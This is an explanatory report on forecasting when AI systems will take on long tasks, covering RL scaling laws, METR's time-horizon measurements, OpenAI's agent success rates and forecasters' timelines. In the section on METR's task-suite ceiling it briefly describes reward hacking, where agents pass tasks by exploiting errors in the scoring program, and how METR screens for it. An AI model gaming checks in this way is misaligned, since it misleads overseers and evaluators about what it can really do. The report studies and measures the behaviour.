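# When AI systems will be widely used for long tasks, and how the forecast depends on reinforcement-learning scaling

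## What is being forecast, and why does reinforcement learning matter to it?

Since about 2020, AI companies have built general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, operate software on a user's behalf. The early systems handled requests that would take a person seconds or minutes. Much of the debate about the future of AI is now about when such systems will take on jobs that occupy a skilled person for days, weeks or months, and when businesses will routinely hand those jobs over. Researchers call work long-horizon when it takes many hours or days and its steps depend on one another, so that a wrong decision on the second day can spoil the third week's work.

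Forecasts of when AI systems will be widely used for long tasks differ by decades. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how much more a system can do when its developer multiplies the computation spent on reinforcement learning (RL). In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt determines how the model changes.

### Three milestones

Suppose a company wants to replace its old invoicing software, a job that would take an experienced engineer a month. The claim "AI can do month-long software projects" could mean several different things.

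It could mean that a system passes a test. Researchers write out the project in full, give the system an isolated computer, let it work, and run automatic checks on the finished program. If half of the attempts pass, the system completes month-long tasks at a 50% success rate. (Researchers call the length of task that a system completes at a stated rate its time horizon.)

Or it could mean that the system does the job reliably for a real company. Nobody has written out the project in full, the old software has undocumented features, and the accounts department changes its requirements in week two. A 50% success rate is also not much use to an employer who cannot tell which attempts succeeded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, use the term "evaluation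 gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in tests than in practice. They note that the software tasks in one prominent benchmark leave out incomplete information, limited resources and coordination between several agents. They add that even 80% success is probably too low for many professions to let a system work alone. In one study they cite, an AI agent's code worked, but people still had to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

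Longer projects are harder to complete reliably because they have more steps that can go wrong. If the invoicing project had 100 steps, all of which had to succeed, a system that got each step right 99% of the time would finish the project only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish 90% of the time. The odds are better in real projects because an engineer can go back and fix a mistake, so noticing errors matters about as much as avoiding them.

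The last milestone is wide deployment, when many organisations routinely give such projects to AI systems. This can come long after a product works. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of the personal computer, which reached early adopters as a mass-market product in 1981 but took another 20 years to reach most American homes. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, a firm that has bought access to AI still has to discover where it is useful, get its staff to use it and rebuild its workflows. In the invoicing example, somebody has to decide who reviews the code and who is responsible for a wrong invoice.

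Using the date of one of these milestones to predict the others requires an assumption about the lag between them. Two forecasters may agree entirely about test performance and still disagree by many years about when AI will be widely used in ordinary office work.

### How developers make and use a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It gives the model broad knowledge, including a good deal about programming.

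RL comes afterwards. Developers had used an earlier version of it to make models' answers fit human preferences, but the version that matters most for long tasks uses problems with checkable answers, such as a maths question with a known solution or a programming exercise with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

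In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, examined the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small model. The training ran for 90 rounds, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of about 46,000 attempts. At a guess of 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens. Leading companies run far larger RL stages, but the process is the same in that the model attempts problems, its attempts are scored, and it is adjusted based on the scores.

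Pretraining gives the model a correction at every token, whereas RL may give it only one score for a whole attempt, however long. For example, a month of work on the invoicing software could end in a single pass or fail.

Inference is the use of the finished model, and inference compute is the computation each use requires. Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before they answer, and a longer chain uses more compute. For extended work, developers turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer on which it can run code. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares training to giving an employee more years of education, and inference to giving the employee more time for each task. The company pays for the education once but pays for the extra time on every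 project.

### Compute, orders of magnitude and scaling laws

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 used to make the prediction and 4 to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

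Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at roughly 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, an increase of a little under two orders of magnitude.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates performance to the resources spent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

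L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute (or data, or model size), L is the loss, meaning the error in the model's predictions, and L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall. The exponent α determines how fast extra resources reduce the error. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends of this type, without a visible floor, over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 11%, and halving it would take around a million times the compute. The pattern was impressively regular, and also expensive to follow. It is an empirical fit, too, and the slope can differ from one setting to another.

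For scores on tests, companies usually draw a different graph. The vertical axis shows the score, and the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. If the points form a straight line, then

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), uses made-up figures to illustrate this. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines a model that costs 1 million dollars to train and solves 20% of important coding tasks, with each tenfold increase in spending adding another 20 points. The last row below continues his pattern by one step.

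| Training cost (dollars) | Tasks solved | Extra cost of the last 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | – |
| 10 million | 40% | 9 million |
| 100 million | 60% | 90 million |
| 1 billion | 80% | 900 million |

On the graph this looks like steady progress. In the accounts, every step costs ten times as much as the one before.

Progress over time depends on how many orders of magnitude of compute a developer adds each year and how much the score rises with each one, b. Fourfold growth a year adds 0.6 of an order of magnitude, so the score rises by 0.6 × b a year. If b is half as large as a forecaster assumed, reaching a given score takes twice as long, other things equal. When the compute is RL compute, b is the RL scaling efficiency, so different estimates of that efficiency lead to different forecast dates.

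The line cannot stay straight forever, since no score passes 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits RL results with an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes in the form

R(C) = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, Rmax is the plateau, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The middle of such a curve looks much like a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* adds that the plateau usually appears only at budgets beyond the reach of most RL training, and that several other research groups use the straight line. Both shapes fit the measured range well, but they diverge at the higher levels of compute that a long-range forecast has to rely on.

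A second reason for caution is that these laws describe prediction error, or scores on problems much like the ones used in training, rather than whether a system can finish the invoicing software. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific ability will appear, even where overall performance improves smoothly.

Better methods can also replace some of the extra compute. Amodei describes this as shifting the curve. In his example, an improvement worth a factor of two would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Forethought objects that such improvements don't change the slope, so the next 20 points still cost ten times as much, though the starting cost is lower. Both descriptions are correct, and the forecast depends on how often such improvements arrive.

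### How RL became the new thing to scale

According to Amodei, companies mainly scaled pretraining between 2020 and 2023. The shift towards scaling RL became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. Its charts showed accuracy rising with both RL compute and inference compute, on logarithmic axes. OpenAI also reported that o1 learned through RL to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. An engineer needs the same skills to get through a month of work, which is largely why people connect RL with long tasks.

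The Chinese company DeepSeek soon followed with a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described RL on chains of thought as an additional way of scaling alongside pretraining. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models were using RL to improve reasoning.

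At first, RL was very attractive because it cost little compared with pretraining. If pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A developer can therefore scale RL through the first few orders of magnitude with little effect on the total cost, but after that RL can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

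### From compute to wide use

The case for expecting AI to take over month-long projects depends on several claims, each building on the last. Companies will keep adding compute and will use much of it for reinforcement learning (RL). More RL will lengthen the tasks that systems complete in tests. Systems that complete longer tasks in tests will become dependable in real work, and organisations will then adopt them. People can accept most of these claims and still disagree about one.

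The supply of compute is one such place. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether shortages of energy or data will slow its growth, and note that companies may cut investment if revenue is lower than expected.

The next link, from RL compute to capability, is the most contested. In early 2025 Amodei argued that RL was still at the start of its curve and could deliver big gains quickly. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), grants that RL taught models to make good use of long chains of thought, but he attributes most of the early improvement to the longer chains themselves and thinks that further RL compute adds little capability for its cost. If he is right, much of the cost of better performance recurs every time a model does a task, because it has to generate a long chain each time. Outsiders can't easily check either position. Amodei has seen confidential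 training data, but he also runs a company that sells AI models. Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, had to work from published charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis.

The forecast also depends on whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work. Automatic tests can confirm that the new software adds up an invoice correctly, but they are much worse at showing whether the accounts staff can use it or the next engineer can maintain it. Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well RL training generalises beyond maths and coding. A forecaster who expects it to generalise poorly could accept a steep RL curve and still doubt that AI systems will soon be able to complete the month-long project.

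Experts also disagree about how long adoption will take. According to Bengio and colleagues, some expect the delay to shrink once firms see clear productivity gains, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is.

The later links also affect the earlier ones. AI research consists partly of long software projects, so systems that can complete them may speed up the search for better training methods. Forethought also points out that even very poor returns per unit of compute can be worth paying for if each generation of systems earns enough to fund the next. A system that finishes the invoicing project may be worth far more to a company than one that stops four-fifths of the way through. But if customers adopt the systems slowly, there may be less money for the compute at the start of the chain.

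## How long a task can AI systems do now?

The two best sources of evidence give very different answers. METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks of known length. The strongest model on its chart in mid-2026 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two working days or more. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, AI agents working without help still failed more than half the time on real two-to-four-hour assignments from its researchers. Much of the gap comes from which tasks were chosen and whose working time was used to measure their length.

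### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete it as quickly as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts the task as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

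The current set has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and a program can check the result of each. A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

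METR then runs the model as an agent and lets it attempt every task several times, six in the current procedure. Each attempt passes or fails. Models pass most of the short tasks and fail more of the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the success rates, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The formula that METR (2026) published in March can be written as

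p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which makes the 80% horizon h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β were 0.6, the curve would be flatter, and the 80% horizon would fall from 15 minutes to 6 while the 50% horizon stayed at 60. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how far an employer could rely on them.

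The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended, a common misreading that METR (2026) corrected in January. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

METR's task lengths also reflect how long the work takes someone new to the project. The people it times have never seen the code before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a METR researcher likens a one-month task on this scale to a new hire's first project. If an experienced engineer would take a month to replace a company's invoicing software, the same task could be a good deal longer in METR's units.

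### From minutes to days

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the estimates METR (2026) released in January. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Mythos figures are METR's, as reported on Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
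|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR recalculated the doubling time as 196 days for the whole period (growth of about 3.6 times a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7 times a year) and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17 times a year).

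Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's change of test tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimated task length for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%, so growth between the two models looks faster.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth from GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, fell within this easier range. The later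 rise from 1 hour to 12, which took about a year, was entirely above it.

There is other evidence that progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score built from many benchmarks, which also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The estimated growth rate seems more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the tasks were half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length could change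 the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, because METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

The trend also mainly describes software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

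### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time if it has enough tasks that the model fails. By 2026 it was running out of such tasks. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, and only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" is roughly the highest result the task set can support.

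Small choices in the analysis can change the estimates for the strongest models. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a term that penalised steep curves. This made all the curves slightly too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tried other changes that would have been just as reasonable. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

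The human times are another source of error. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and about a fifth of its estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks labeled as longest probably take less time than their labels say, because overestimating a task's time can place it among the longest. A rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 7 hours 40 minutes. All of these results lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is wide mostly because the result depends on which tasks are in the set.

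Measurements of earlier models had a similar problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's set at the time had only 14 tasks in that range. A few lucky passes could therefore change a model's position on the plot.

A model's estimated time horizon also depends on how METR counts cheating. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the attempts for this both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 attempts at a long task but cheats in 4 of the passes. Its success rate is 60% if the cheats count as passes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if METR throws them out.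 When the task is near the model's horizon, that choice could move the estimate by many hours. Scoring can also be too harsh, and Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents were marked down for aiming for a score threshold that their instructions had given them.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a harder set of tests that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That second-hand doubling time is consistent with the older figures. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September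 would mean a doubling about every four months, although the two numbers come from different sets of tasks.

METR also tested the models on work that depends on judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks...* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

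METR has also tried measuring AI agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* (2026) describes the first trial, in which agents tried to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. Human work cost around $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Six models were each given up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Beyond those budgets, people achieved more for the same money. The best agent achieved an improvement of about 1.5%.

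### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The 80% horizon is the more useful figure for most employers, and Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to derive it from the 50% one. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has already been working. Success then behaves like the decay of a radioactive substance:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks, with its success rate halving for each additional hour. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon should be h × log₂(1/0.8), or about a third of h (0.32h).

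METR's fitted curves give a smaller fraction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's first paper, put the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 on the older tasks, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a little less than a fifth. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of around 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

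So recent models fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than Ord's model predicts. With a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 30% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

One reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk of error alone would make each of these tasks roughly a coin toss. Instead, the model can do some kinds of task and not others, and mixing them produces a flat curve.

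Recovery from mistakes would have a similar effect. METR tried a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. For Opus 4.6, it also puts the 80% horizon at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. That could be because agents correct their mistakes, or because the agents still on track after several hours mostly had easier tasks. The curve can't distinguish between the two.

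Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also an artefact of the curve fitting. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and even a few such failures make the fitted logistic curve much flatter. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell even though the model's results had only improved, which suggests that the 12-hour figure is somewhat too high and the original 80% figure somewhat too low.

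Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is uncertain. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours on METR's chart. That is a quarter of the model's 50% horizon of 16 hours, whereas the one-tenth ratio for Opus 4.6 would give about 1.6 hours. The curve for Mythos may be steeper, but the 16 hours is only a lower bound, so the ratio means little and 4 hours is best treated as a rough reading.

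### Agents on real research work

Critics have long doubted that METR's tasks resemble actual jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. There was nothing to compare METR's tasks with until late 2026, when OpenAI and Google began publishing success rates for the work their own staff give to agents.

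OpenAI released its first figures in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that a person still had to step in more than half the time on tasks of four to eight hours.

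OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided an update in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and how long the tasks take people. Success varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

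METR's formula gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean as time horizons. If the two groups of tasks stand for lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), the calculation gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The lower row is a guess, extrapolated from only two data points that are both far above 16 minutes.

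Naam also estimates a task length of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, after raising the company's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. He gets about 9 minutes for Google, which released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He concludes that the familiar charts overstate what AI can do in real work by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and that the gap is growing.

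The size of those factors depends on the test horizons used for comparison. They imply horizons of around 9 and 6 hours at 80% success. Naam estimated these from the models' scores on the capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. METR did not measure them. If his own 4-hour reading for Mythos were used instead, the gaps would be about 15-fold and 27-fold. Those gaps are still large, and much of the disagreement is about what else could explain them.

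One possible explanation is that staff choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The figures exaggerate the progress if researchers learned which jobs agents handle well, but understate it if they gave better models harder jobs. In the second case, an 80% horizon could stay at 16 minutes even though the models had improved a good deal.

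Failures caused by unclear instructions are harder to classify. METR avoids the problem by writing its tasks carefully. It seems unfair to blame an agent for failing a request that no engineer could have understood. But a good engineer would ask the accounts department what it meant, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace the invoicing software should probably count at least some of these failures.

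The most important reply is that these measures count different people's time. METR counts the hours of people new to the project, whereas OpenAI's tasks are ones its own researchers know well. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. If the full factor applied, a 16-minute job at OpenAI would take 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and a 9-minute job at Google would take an hour and a half. Both would then be fairly close to the 4-hour reading for Mythos, though not to Naam's higher estimates. However, ten is the upper end of the range, and nobody has timed METR's contractors on OpenAI's tasks.

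Even with all of these allowances, the gap probably doesn't disappear. METR found in its own follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks...*, OpenAI's researchers similarly complained that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

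OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite their low success rates. A failed attempt may waste little time if someone spots the problem quickly, and an attempt that needs a single correction can still save most of a day. In October the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

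## When do forecasters expect AI to handle long tasks, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026, a prominent group of forecasters concluded that AI systems would probably take over AI research during 2027. A few months earlier, a panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals in every office job. The dates differ partly because the groups were predicting different things and partly because they disagree about how AI research works.

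Few well-known forecasts give a date for AI handling month-long tasks. Most are about milestones such as an AI system that can replace a company's research staff, which would have to manage projects lasting weeks or months. If such a system arrives in 2027, AI will be able to handle long tasks in at least one field by then. It might still be unable to carry out a long project in another field, such as replacing a company's invoicing software, and organisations would need more time to adopt it.

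### The forecasts as of November 2026

Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group released its latest forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main milestone they forecast is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. All of the group's forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years.

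The group also forecasts a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be better than the best human experts at virtually every task. A TED-AI could certainly replace the invoicing software, whereas a SAR might be good at little besides AI research.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RL from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also expects very fast progress. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the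 end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

These dates are early even among people who worry about AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the usual view in that community is that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives his own median of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, was about a decade away.

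The table also includes two expert surveys and Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, ran one survey in 2023, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports the results. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the other in spring 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | probably in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
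| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | as above |
| Christiano | November 2026 | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year | developers do not slow down |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | no slowdown |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated in September 2026 | automated AI researcher | March 2028 | a company goal |
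| Patel | November 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | – |
| Alexander | by June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | – |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | about a decade | – |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 | – |
| FRI expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 | if it happens before 2100 |
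| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | median 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | machines can fully automate every occupation | median 2116 | – |

The table omits two well-known sceptics because they dispute how AI will advance more than when. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI.

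OpenAI's date also differs from the others because it is a goal, and a company can set a goal it is unlikely to meet. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called the date an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

The early dates are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz were both responding to METR's study, in which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he wrote before its November update, so his 2034 date may be out of date. The condition about slowing down also matters, because Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want companies to slow down. If companies do, a forecast for 2027 could fail even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

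### Biological anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and when a developer would be able to afford it. She used the human brain as a guide to the first question and extended trends to answer the second.

As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra took five plausible guesses at the computation required and combined them in a weighted average. One natural guess, for example, is that a system as intelligent as a person needs about as much computing capacity as a brain. The wait is then

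years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / log₁₀(growth per year)

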